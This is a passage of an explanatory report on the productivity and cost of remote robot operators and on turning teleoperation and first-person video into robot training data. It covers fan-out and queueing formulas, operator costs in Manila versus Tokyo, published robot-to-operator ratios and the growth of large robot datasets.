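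The excavator study separated the effects of the view and the controls by changing one thing at a time. The drivers first stayed in the cab but saw only camera footage through a headset. For the three drivers with results, this increased the original time by 33% to 94%. Moving to an identical seat outside the machine, without its tilt and vibration, made little further difference, and neither did replacing the headset with screens. Replacing the levers with joysticks added another 23% to 105% of the original time.

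Working through a robot arm seems to hinder remote operators more than watching on a screen does. Draper describes an experiment in which people did a task by hand, then by hand while watching it on television, and finally with a remote arm and television. The arm slowed them far more than the television did. This may explain why distance made so little difference in the Chinese surgical trial, where the remote and local surgeons both worked through a robot.

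The mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's also hurts performance. A person wearing a headset can reach somewhere the robot can't, or turn her wrist further than its joints allow. A leader arm prevents much of this because its joints have similar limits to the robot's. Some hardware is also too slow. Oak Ridge's operators had trouble with an arm that moved at up to 0.61 metres a second, until engineers changed the gears to allow 0.91.

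### What better equipment has improved

Leader arms have reduced the delays and failures caused by mismatch. In *U-ARM* (2025), a very cheap leader arm cut task times by 39% compared with a handheld game controller, with a similar success rate. On a construction robot in *KUKAloha* (2026), people using virtual or augmented reality succeeded in 35% of attempts and hit something in 55%. With a leader arm, they succeeded in 60% and took 78 seconds. When software also lined up the tool automatically, they succeeded in 80% and took 44 seconds. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the software cut the time per finished task from 129 seconds to 54.

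Zhou and colleagues went further by having the leader arm warn its operator. They trained software on 500 recordings, including some failures, to estimate whether her current movement was likely to succeed. When the estimate fell, motors in the leader arm resisted the movement and nudged her hand in a better direction, but she could overrule them. This brought the time ratio down to 6.2 and raised the success rate to 98.5%, making operators nearly as reliable as people working by hand, but still far slower.

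The best interface depends on the task. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) found that a virtual-reality controller worked better for pushing buttons, while a 3D mouse, a knob the user pushes and twists, worked better for turning knobs. *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou et al., 2026) points out that earlier comparisons almost all involve stationary objects, so they are a poor guide to work on a moving conveyor belt.

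Guiding a robot's arm by hand is faster than controlling it remotely, even with good controls. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people recorded 481 successful demonstrations of five tasks by guiding the arm directly, compared with 151 and 28 in the same time with two teleoperation systems. Someone who only wants recordings may therefore do better to hire people near the robots, even at higher wages.

### Practice, and differences between operators

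Engineers often describe the effect of practice with a power law,

$$T_n = T_1\,n^{-b},$$

where $T_n$ is the time for the $n$th attempt and $b$ shows how quickly a person improves. If each doubling of practice saves 20%, a task that takes 100 seconds at first will take 64 seconds on the fourth attempt and 26 on the sixty-fourth. Short experiments may therefore make operators look much slower than they would be after a month in the job.

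In the eye-instrument test, people took longer with the robot than by hand. The difference shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt but was still 74 seconds on the fourth. People learned to join up their short, separate movements, but the instrument didn't move detectably faster. It still moved at a quarter of the manual speed, so practice probably can't close the gap.

None of these experiments followed beginners long enough to show how many hours they need to become competent. There is also little evidence on whether gaming skills help. Ali Pour and colleagues compared one operator who was used to virtual reality with one who wasn't, and the experienced one was about a quarter faster at both tasks. That operator was slower at painting by hand, so the advantage in the painting task must have come from handling the robot. But with only one person in each group, the difference could have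 nothing to do with experience of virtual reality.

Operators differ a lot. The slowest of the four excavator drivers took 3.1 times as long remotely as in the cab, and the best two took 1.6 times as long. Even in the cab, a Volvo study found productivity differences of up to 300% between experienced drivers, according to Construction Briefing's *The tech a former Caterpillar exec claims can improve even the best*. At the JET fusion reactor, three qualified operators took very different times to install similar tiles, and each operator's time also varied from tile to tile. Removing that variation could have saved up to 41% of the time. An employer might gain as much from choosing and training operators well as from buying better controls.

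### Fatigue and motion sickness

Draper reports that one person could operate an arm continuously for four hours but recommends a limit of two, with a second qualified operator to take over. If the relief operator has nothing else to do, this doubles the labour cost. Robots may also need breaks, since the motors in Ali Pour and colleagues' humanoid overheated during long sessions.

Motion sickness seems to depend partly on where the operator sits. One of four excavator drivers felt too ill to complete the headset test in the cab, and another managed only one run. Both later completed the task with the same headset in a seat that didn't move. The problem for them seems to have been watching camera footage while feeling the real machine move, and a remote operator doesn't feel that movement. Four drivers are too few to show how many people could wear a headset for a whole shift.

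Repetition is tiring even without sickness. Fernando Flores, who trains robots at the San Francisco startup Encord, told the Los Angeles Times that he can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, and that the repetition can cause discomfort. He still often spills the coffee and deletes those recordings. Collections of successful demonstrations therefore show little about how often operators fail.

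### The missing comparison

No study has compared offshore operators with on-site workers doing the same ordinary paid job. In most of the laboratory tests, the operator is near the robot and the timed work lasts a few minutes. FamilyMart estimates that its robot and shelf save about 70% of the work on drinks, but that figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how productive the operators in Manila are. Tutor Intelligence, a Massachusetts company, could make part of the comparison, because its operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines control robot arms at the same 100-robot site. An employer would need to know how many tasks each group finishes per paid hour, and what it breaks, over several months.

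Such a study should also include people on site who follow remote instructions. *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) compared a remotely controlled robot with a person wearing a headset that showed them how to move the ultrasound probe. The two produced similar results, though an ordinary hands-on scan was better than either. The person applied force more consistently than the robot, which needed someone on site to set it up. An employer who has to keep a person on site anyway could give them a suitable headset, which costs about 1,000 Canadian dollars, instead of using a robot.

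## How many robots one operator can look after, and what the work then costs

Remote work is so slow that giving each robot its own operator rarely saves money, even at Manila wages. Telexistence estimates that each of its restocking arms replaces one to three hours of human work a day. If an operator took seven times as long as a Tokyo shop worker to do two hours of that work, she would cost $21 and the shop worker $16. One operator per robot can still be worthwhile where having people on site is very expensive or dangerous, as on an oil platform or inside a fusion reactor.

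Partial autonomy lowers the cost because the operator's slowness affects only the tasks left to her. Suppose the arm's software shelves 96% of the drinks. A shop worker would take about five minutes to shelve the remaining 4%. The operator takes seven times as long, or 34 minutes, which costs 84 cents in Manila. She can spend the rest of her shift on other robots.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep working. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate its upper limit from two times:

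$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 .$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to help $NT/IT$ others, so she can manage at most $NT/IT + 1$ robots. If each robot runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the limit is five.

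The human share, the fraction of a robot's working time in which a person controls it, is $IT/(NT+IT)$, or $1/FO$. With five robots per operator, the human share is 20%. The roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used nearly the same quantity in their 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, under the name "robot attention demand". They point out that direct teleoperation leaves almost no neglect time, so the fan-out is one. They also warn against pursuing a long neglect time for its own sake, because a robot can run longer between interventions just by moving more slowly, and then it gets less done.

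Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on the operator as well as the robot. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood began by timing how long simulated robots ran alone before getting stuck. These estimates were much too long, because people often redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or didn't trust it and gave it shorter tasks than it could handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could control.

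### Why operators manage fewer robots than the formula allows

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, and that an intervention takes the same time however many robots she has. Olsen and Wood divide an intervention into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, working out what to do and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and understanding also takes longer if the robots are in different situations. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks showed little benefit from using more than about eight robots.

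Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time $WT$ that a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1 .$$

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones, with different amounts of help from software. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can handle, by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed her, and less of it because she was busy with another. One group, whose software showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, got absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. With three people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but it is believable that lapses in attention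 limit how many drones one person can handle.

A robot that sends an alert when it stops avoids much of this problem, though only for errors that its software detects. The queue remains. If requests reach one operator at random, and most take a short time but a few take much longer, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on a request:

$$W = S\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

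where $S$ is the average time she spends on one and $\rho$ is the fraction of her time that she is busy. The table uses interventions that average 30 seconds.

| Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |

Filling the last few percentage points of an operator's time therefore wastes a lot of robot time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found in a simulation that operators may achieve more when working below their maximum capacity.

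An employer can keep operators busier without long waits by letting them share a queue. If ten people take requests from the same list and each is busy 90% of the time, the average wait falls from 4.5 minutes to 20 seconds, because somebody is usually about to finish. This gives a large control centre an advantage over a single freelancer with her own set of robots.

Having operators share a queue doesn't help when all the robots stop for the same reason. A faulty software update could cause this, as could a drinks company changing the shape of a popular bottle. If 50 robots stop at once and each needs 30 seconds of help, one operator reaches the last of them after more than 24 minutes. Ten operators sharing 500 robots would take just as long. The number of operators needed for such an event can't be worked out from the normal rate of requests.

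In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's robotaxis can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but some asked a person to confirm first. Waymo said afterwards that the sudden increase in requests had created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. A restocking company can plan for average demand and accept occasional delays, because drinks can wait half an hour for somebody to pick them up. A robotaxi company has to pay for spare staff or build cars that need confirmation less often.

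### Do Telexistence's figures add up?

Outsource Accelerator, relaying Rest of World's report, says that each operator in Manila manages up to 50 robots, which falter about 4% of the time. Telexistence gives the robot's maximum output as 1,000 drinks a day. If 4% of drinks need help, the number of interventions for each continuously staffed seat is

$$50 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.04 = 2{,}000 \text{ a day},$$

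or one every 43 seconds, day and night.

That is very demanding for someone who has to put on a headset, understand what has happened and pick up a bottle with a robot's arm. If she averages 30 seconds, she is busy 69% of the time and robots wait about 68 seconds. At 40 seconds she is busy 93% of the time, and the formula gives a wait of more than eight minutes. The true wait would be shorter because a stopped robot can't make another request. With 50 robots that otherwise run round the clock, it would be about two and a half minutes. At 45 seconds, she can't keep up with 2,000 requests a day.

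The phrase "4% of the time" may instead mean 4% of the hours in which a robot is moving drinks. If each drink takes 30 seconds, 1,000 drinks keep the robot busy for a little over eight hours, and 4% of that is 20 minutes. Fifty robots would then need just under 17 hours of attention a day, which one seat could provide if the requests came evenly. The phrase can't mean 4% of every 24 hours if one person looks after 50 robots, because the fan-out limit at a human share of 4% is 25, and 50 robots would need 48 hours of attention a day.

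The older failure rate from NVIDIA, under 2%, more clearly refers to drinks. At 2%, an operator looking after 50 robots would get a request every 86 seconds.

The number of staff suggests a lower ratio. Staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 3.5 people working 48 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The 60 or so operators that Human Progress mentions could therefore fill about 17 seats, or roughly 18 robots per seat if 300 shops have one robot each. Even if 4% of drinks need help, each seat would get a request every two minutes at that ratio, which is much easier to believe. At 50 robots per seat, Astro Robotics would need only 21 people.

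So "up to 50" is more likely to describe a quiet shift than the average. Some of the staff may also supervise, train or record data, and many shops probably sell fewer than 1,000 drinks a day. An employer that planned for 50 robots per operator could end up with a third of the people it needed.

### The cost of a robot-hour

The cost of running a robot for an hour is approximately

$$C = H + N + \frac{w}{F},$$

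where $H$ is the hourly cost of the hardware, $N$ is the cost of the network connection, $w$ is the operator's hourly wage and $F$ is the number of robots she actually looks after. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years and works eight hours a day costs $1.37 an hour, without repairs. A connection at $50 a month adds 21 cents, for a total of about $1.60.

The table compares wages of $1.50 in Manila and $8 in Tokyo. Its figures for the two lower human shares are based on operators being busy 70% of the time, so a human share of 5% gives 14 robots per operator instead of the theoretical 20.

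| Human share | Robots per operator | Cost per robot-hour, Manila | Cost per robot-hour, Tokyo | Saving from hiring in Manila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full teleoperation) | 1 | $3.10 | $9.60 | 68% |
| 5% | 14 | $1.71 | $2.17 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 140 | $1.61 | $1.66 | 3% |

With full teleoperation, a Tokyo operator and her robot cost more than a shop worker, so the arrangement loses money even if she works just as fast. Using a Manila operator saves money only if she takes less than 2.6 times as long as the shop worker, and in nearly all the tests of remote work, operators were slower than that.

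If a robot needs a human operator for 0.5% of its working time, moving the operator's job from Tokyo to Manila saves about 5 cents per hour of robot work. Cutting the robot's cost by 5% would save more. Because wages make so little difference, the employer can choose operators for their language, their distance from the robot or the laws where they live.

The wage gap between Manila and Tokyo matters for longer if operators must be paid to wait while robots stand idle. Astro Robotics' 60 operators earn a total of $15,000 to $19,000 a month, or $50 to $63 for each of 300 shops. Operators in Tokyo would cost five or six times as much, roughly $250 to $380 per shop. The robot replaces one to three hours of daily work, worth about $240 to $720 a month, so Tokyo wages could cancel out most of the benefit. The human share may be only 4%, but the shops need somebody on duty all night, even when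 the robots have little to do. If each shop needed a tenth of the present staff, hiring in Manila instead of Tokyo would save only $20 or $30 per shop each month.

### Published ratios for other robots

Companies count robots and operators in different ways, and the robots need very different kinds of help.

| Robots | Robots per operator | Who reports it | How they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop restocking arms | Up to 50 | Rest of World, through Outsource Accelerator | Most robots assigned to one person; staff numbers suggest about 18 |
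| Robotaxis | About 43 | Waymo, to a US senator | Whole fleet divided by assistants on duty |
| Delivery robots | – | Companies mostly publish claims about autonomy | – |
| Robot arms reaching through clutter | 4 | Researchers | Robots guided at once in an experiment |

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If every car were on the road and every assistant constantly busy, each car would be getting help 2.3% of the time. The real share is probably lower because assistants need some idle time, though the ratio includes parked and charging cars, which makes it look better than it is. The assistants can help so many cars because they don't watch or drive them. In Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026),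 Waymo says that a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, gets advice within seconds on average, and often resolves the question by itself.

Some delivery robots have needed near-constant guidance, and others only occasional rescue. If Kiwibot's operators took three seconds to choose each waypoint, and each robot needed a new one every ten seconds, the fan-out formula would allow three robots per operator. Starship claims 99% autonomy, which would allow up to 100 robots per operator if each robot needed help 1% of the time. But the company might be measuring autonomy by trips or distance instead of time.

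*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested a person who occasionally guided software as it planned how a robot arm could reach an object among others. With a five-minute limit per scene, 20 scenes could take her up to 100 minutes one at a time, or up to 25 minutes in groups of four. Guiding four at once made planning slightly slower and less successful. Even with only four robots, the system waited an average of 15 seconds for her input.

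None of the commercial robot-to-operator ratios comes with figures for the number and length of interventions. An employer would need those figures to work out whether a similar operation could match the ratio. Senator Ed Markey's office says he asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often people intervene, and none would tell him.

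## How remote operation is turned into training data

A recording of an hour's teleoperation can be worth far more than the work itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that Encord, a San Francisco startup, charges customers up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. An operator in Manila earns about $1.50 an hour. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Encord's price also has to cover robots, premises, Californian wages and discarded recordings.

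### One demonstration, from script to test

Suppose a company wants a policy that pours coffee. Somebody first writes a task script that sets out what the operator should do, what counts as finished and what to change between attempts. Flores moves the mug and rearranges the counter so that the policy can't succeed by memorising one set of positions.

The operator then performs the task on a rig. The rig in *FineART* (2026) has a pair of leader arms and two robot arms that copy them. Four cameras, one above, one low down and one on each wrist, record 30 images a second, while the robot logs its joint readings 300 times a second. Software has to match each image to the joint readings from the same instant. If they are a tenth of a second apart, the recorded position of a gripper moving at 30 centimetres a second will be 3 centimetres from where the image shows it.

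The recorded "action" is often the leader arm's position rather than the robot arm's, as in *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026). When the robot presses on something, the leader arm can move further than the blocked robot arm, and the gap between them determines how hard the robot's motors push. Recording only the robot arm's position would miss this.

Flores then filters his recordings, deleting his spills and rejecting any recording with more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds. A trainer at a Chinese centre gets about three and a half usable hours from an eight-hour day, according to *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*. But deleting every bad pour leaves the policy with no examples of how to recover from one.

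People then label what remains. For *FineART*, one team made the recordings, a second described them in words and a third checked a sample. The teams processed 40,543 demonstrations, averaging two and a half minutes each. The descriptions affect how well the policy learns. When *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced detailed descriptions with one verb and one noun, its policies predicted robot movements less accurately.

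Training uses the copying method from the start of this report, except that most policies now predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. With $o_t$ for the images and joint readings at moment $t$, $\ell$ for the written instruction and $H$ for the number of actions in a chunk, the simplest version looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \lVert \hat{a}_{t+k} - a_{t+k} \rVert^2, \qquad (\hat{a}_t, \dots, \hat{a}_{t+H-1}) = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell),$$

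where $a$ is what the operator did and $\hat{a}$ is the policy's prediction. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, used chunks of 30 actions at 30 actions a second, so each prediction covered one second.

Predicting actions in chunks reduces the build-up of small errors. A policy that chooses a new action 30 times a second has 30 chances each second to drift into a position that no operator recorded, where its next choice is likely to be worse. Chunks also help with pauses. If an operator paused before gripping the pot, the images during the pause are almost identical, and a policy that predicts one action at a time may stay still forever. A one-second chunk can include the end of the pause. However, chunks slow the robot's reactions, since it may carry on with an old plan after the pot has slipped. Many systems therefore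 carry out part of a chunk and then predict a new one.

Minimising squared error also teaches a policy to average the operators' movements. If half the operators reach round the left of a bottle and half round the right, the average goes straight into it. Allshire and colleagues, like many other developers, instead train policies to generate one plausible movement at a time from the range that operators recorded.

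Finally, the company has to test the policy on a real robot. Allshire and colleagues gave each version 50 attempts at each of three tasks, after training on 7,000 hours of robot data. The best results were 73.5% for throwing bottles into a bin, 35% for loading a dish rack and 2% for turning mugs the right way up. They also checked whether measurements made without running the robot could replace these trials. A standard one, the loss on recordings kept out of training, did not predict how well a policy performed on the robot. The distance between the policy's predicted movements and the operator's did predict performance, but it couldn't show how the robot would fail.

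### Six ways to record a task

Operating a robot is only one way to record training data, and the table compares the main methods. The speeds for leader arms and headsets come from the household tasks that Zhou and colleagues timed, and the price of an ALOHA station comes from *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Equipment | Speed | What the recording contains |
|---|---|---|---|
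| Leader arms | Robot and leader arms; about $20,000 for ALOHA | 7–8 times slower than by hand | Movements the robot can repeat exactly; rarely touch |
| Headset | Robot and consumer headset | About 11 times slower | Robot movements, including errors from mismatched arms |
| Exoskeleton | Robot and a jointed frame the operator wears | – | Posture of the whole arm, which suits humanoids |
| Hand-held gripper | Gripper with camera and sensors; no robot | Close to working by hand | The gripper's path, but not the robot's joints |
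| First-person video | Head-worn camera or phone | Normal working speed | Great variety; software estimates the hand's position, and forces are missing |
| Simulation | Computers | Many copies at once | Exact positions, but unreliable contact |

Companies often combine methods. *Cortex 2.0*, from a warehouse robotics developer, uses head cameras to record a lot of ordinary work cheaply, hand-held grippers for contact-heavy jobs such as sorting screws, and teleoperation for long tasks and soft objects. Simulation also contributes a lot of data. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) includes a simulated collection of more than 3,600 hours, longer than most collections from real robots.

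### From RoboTurk to half a million hours

RoboTurk, a Stanford project, showed early on that people could record demonstrations over the internet from almost anywhere. Users watched a robot arm in a web browser and moved an iPhone through the air to control it. In *RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), remote contractors recorded 137.5 hours of demonstrations on simulated arms during 22 hours of use, because many could work at once. A sorting task took people 90 seconds on average with the phone, 79 with a virtual-reality controller and 151 with a keyboard.

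Real arms were harder to share. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019) used three, so a server queued users and gave each arm to one person at a time. Software smoothed sudden hand movements, and staff near the robots watched for trouble. After a five-minute tutorial and a supervised first hour, 54 people recorded 111 hours in a week, using the arms to search through clutter, stack cups and flatten laundry. They finished faster with experience, mainly because they turned the phone more skilfully.

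ALOHA, the low-cost two-armed system from 2023, also popularised predicting actions in chunks. Its developers reported success rates of 80% to 90% on fine tasks, such as inserting a battery, after about ten minutes of demonstrations per task. Open X-Embodiment pooled existing recordings in 2023, and DROID recorded the same kind of arm in hundreds of different scenes in 2024. The figures below come mostly from Ma and colleagues' comparison.

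| Collection | Hours | Robots and people |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTurk on real arms (2019) | 111 | 3 arms, 54 remote users, one week |
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | 2,000–3,000 | 60 pooled datasets, 22 kinds of robot |
| DROID (2024) | 350 | 50 collectors, 12 months, 564 scenes |
| Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) | Over 10,000 | The company's own robots, 7 kinds |
| AgiBot World (2025) | 2,976 | 100 robots, 217 tasks |
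| ABC-130K (2026) | 3,553 | Inexpensive two-armed robots, 195 tasks |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 14,228 factory workers with head cameras |
| Generalist's GEN-1 (2026) | Over 500,000 | People with wearable devices |

Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K, which by their account was the largest open teleoperation collection in June 2026. Generalist, an American robotics company, has more than 100 times as many hours because its workers don't need robots to record them. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, claimed 270,000 hours, with more than 10,000 added each week. Outsiders can't check these figures or how varied the recordings are.

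### Robot schools and filmed kitchens

Encord has built a furnished living room, kitchen and bathroom in a test facility in Hayward, California. One operator scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, walks back to her controls and makes a robot put them away. Another plugs cables into a copy of a data-centre rack all day. Elsewhere, people in smart glasses sort plastic plates by hand.

China has organised this work on a larger scale. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 40 state-owned centres, and Yang reports in CNN's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that plans for at least 60 have been announced. Sixth Tone's *Inside China's Robot Training Factory* describes a 4,000-square-metre site in Shanghai where young operators guide robots through thousands of everyday tasks. At some centres, operators wear headsets and exoskeletons, according to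 SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). A company in Fujian told China Daily (2026) that it planned a site where robots would work 24 hours a day. Most operators at these centres work beside the robots, so the centres don't save money by hiring abroad.

First-person video is much easier to collect. Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries who film themselves cooking, cleaning and looking after pets. They send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, about 40 hours each. At that rate, they record as many hours in under two hours as DROID collected in a year, though much of the footage may be unusable. Objectways, a company that does similar work, can use only about half of what people submit.

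Filming typically pays $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, according to Yang, but some people earn less. Objectways pays a 25-year-old in Chennai about 250 rupees ($3) an hour, according to Devadasan's *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (2026). In China, a common rate is 20 yuan (also about $3) an hour. People who wear sensors while tightening screws or picking fruit earn this much, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. So does Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties who films her housework for six hours a day, according to Rest of World. Three dollars is at least twice the estimated hourly pay of Manila's robot operators.

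At that rate, recording can be very cheap. The online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years, and hopes eventually to involve 600,000 people. At 20 yuan an hour, those 10 million hours would cost about $30 million. The same money would buy 30,000 hours of robot data at Encord's highest price. Even if JD.com rejected half its footage, it would have over 150 times as many hours. But footage of somebody washing up contains no robot movements, so it isn't interchangeable with robot data.

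Consent is a bigger problem with cameras that people wear at work and at home. Thousands of Indian factory workers now wear them, and many fear surveillance, job loss and weak legal protection, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). An employee may find it hard to refuse if her employer sells the footage. In Dongguan, China, a data supplier pays factories for recordings and tells the owners that trained robots will one day work there, which gives the workers on camera a reason to object. At home, the camera also records relatives and visitors who never signed anything. Somebody who changes her mind can ask a company to delete her video, but she can't easily remove its influence from policies that other companies have already trained on it.

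Some customers pay to be recorded. A man in Beijing paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit from a humanoid robot, which spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing. A human housekeeper came too and did most of the chores.

### What more data buys

Variety in the training data often matters more than the number of hours recorded. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that once people had recorded a task in about 16 places, using several objects in each place hardly helped. It recommends using one object per place and as many places as possible, and found that 32 combinations of place and object were generally enough for a policy to work somewhere new. Recording that many is manageable for one simple task, but a general household robot would need to learn thousands of tasks. Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect in first-person video.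 With about the same number of hours, policies trained on a single source had prediction errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as those trained on several sources.

More hours do help, with diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues trained policies on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video, then on 1,500 robot demonstrations, and measured their errors on unfamiliar tasks. The errors roughly followed

$$L = a - b \ln D,$$

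where $L$ is the error, $D$ is the number of hours, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in data therefore reduces the error by the same amount. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours cut it from 0.0234 to 0.0204, or 13%. If that trend somehow continued, halving the remaining error would take about 3 billion hours. Nobody should trust an extrapolation that long, but it happens to fit with the view of Micro1's head of robotics data, who told CNN that robots probably need "billions of hours".

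A small fall in average error can still mean far fewer failures, because a grasp may depend on a few millimetres. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LAPT-Scale* that success on real robots rose from 63.3% to 85.0% as they increased labelled video from 1,000 to 5,000 hours. They work at a JD.com research institute, so their employer has a stake in the value of such video.

Generalist makes the strongest claims. It says that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on several tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, after training on about an hour of robot data for each. On the same tasks, GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a model without any earlier training averaged 19%. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it acknowledges that success rates on other tasks were below 99%. If independent tests confirm the result, the amount of robot data per task will matter much less than it did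 two years ago.

### The 100,000-year gap, and the replies to it

Goldberg compared his figure of 100,000 years of text and images with the largest teleoperation collection he knew of in 2025, which held about one year of data. He told The Robot Report that eight hours of teleoperation produces just eight more hours of data. He also expects robots to need more data than language models, because he thinks physical skill is harder.

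Generalist in effect replied to Goldberg with a heading in its November 2025 announcement, "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its half a million hours of data come to 57 years, which is far more than one year but less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000. Micro1's workers film about 220 years of video a year, and at that rate reaching 100,000 would take some 460 years. JD.com's 10 million hours would be about 1% of the total. Goldberg's warning that closing the gap could take 100,000 years assumed that companies would keep collecting data at the old rate, which they have already far exceeded.

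However, they did so by counting video of people, which Goldberg doesn't think is a good substitute. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, but software struggles to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional video. Purpose-made recordings avoid some of this problem because the person recording can wear wrist sensors and keep her hands in view. They still don't capture forces unless she also wears something that measures them.

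A better objection is that the comparison with language models may overstate how much data robots need. Many robot policies start from a model that has already learned from internet text and images what a mug is and what "put it in the sink" means. The robot data only has to add the movements. Nobody knows how much data that takes, and 100,000 years could be far too high.

Goldberg would rather collect data from robots at work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages, with people helping when a machine dropped one. This costs little extra, but package data won't teach a robot to fold a shirt. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that there isn't yet enough evidence that teleoperation and first-person video will produce robots that work anywhere, and called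 the idea "very unproven". That still seems fair for unfamiliar homes, but less so for a fixed task like folding boxes.

### Are recordings from distant operators as good?

A proper test would have the same people operate the same robot with and without a long-distance delay, then train one policy on each set of recordings. Such a test is hard to find. RoboTurk showed the weaker result that policies can learn from remote workers' demonstrations.

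Distance reduces how much an operator can record. People in California took 24 to 28 seconds longer per task when the simulated robots ran in a data centre in China than when they ran in one in Oregon. If the sorting task took them about 90 seconds with the Oregon data centre, as it did in the earlier phone test, they would have recorded about a quarter fewer demonstrations an hour with the Chinese one.

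Delay could also pair actions with the wrong images. The robot's computer stores each command with the image from the moment the command arrives, but the operator chose that command after seeing an older image. If a mug slips, a local operator's response reaches the robot about 270 milliseconds later, given the delays assumed earlier. For an operator in Manila, the total is about 300 milliseconds with a robot in Tokyo and 380 with one in San Francisco. Most of this is the operator's reaction time, so distance makes an existing problem somewhat worse. Engineers can correct a steady delay by shifting the recorded commands relative to the images. They can also cut out the pauses of a move-and-wait operator, but the movements in between will still be cautious.

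Missing touch is probably the more serious problem, and it affects local operators too. Someone who can't feel a paper cup may squeeze it too hard or wait to see it bend, and a policy trained on her demonstrations learns to do the same. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot data, lists several 2026 collections with touch sensors, one of them over 1,000 hours long. Sensors on the gripper let the policy use contact forces, but the demonstrations don't show how to respond to those forces if the operator couldn't feel them.

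*HumanEgo* (2026) gives some idea of how much is lost when people work through a robot. A policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation served bread successfully 65% of the time, compared with 95% for the same kind of policy trained on 30 minutes of first-person video of people using their own hands. The people in the video moved more smoothly and stood idle less than the teleoperators. This is only one task, but it suggests that an employer who already accepts the faults of teleoperated data may lose little more by hiring operators far away. Tutor Intelligence seems to agree, since only ten of the operators for its Massachusetts site are based in Boston and the rest are abroad.

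### Will first-person video replace teleoperation?

Teleoperation already accounts for only a small share of training data by hours. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot data comes to about 20,000 hours, a fifth the size of one collection of first-person video. They also trained two models of the same kind, one on 5,000 hours of robot data and the other on 5,000 hours of first-person video, then gave both the same further training on robot demonstrations. The model that started with video had a success rate 52.5% higher, in relative terms, on familiar tasks and 90% higher on unfamiliar ones. The robot data came from a limited range of scenes, though, so the gains may be due more to the video's greater variety than to video itself.

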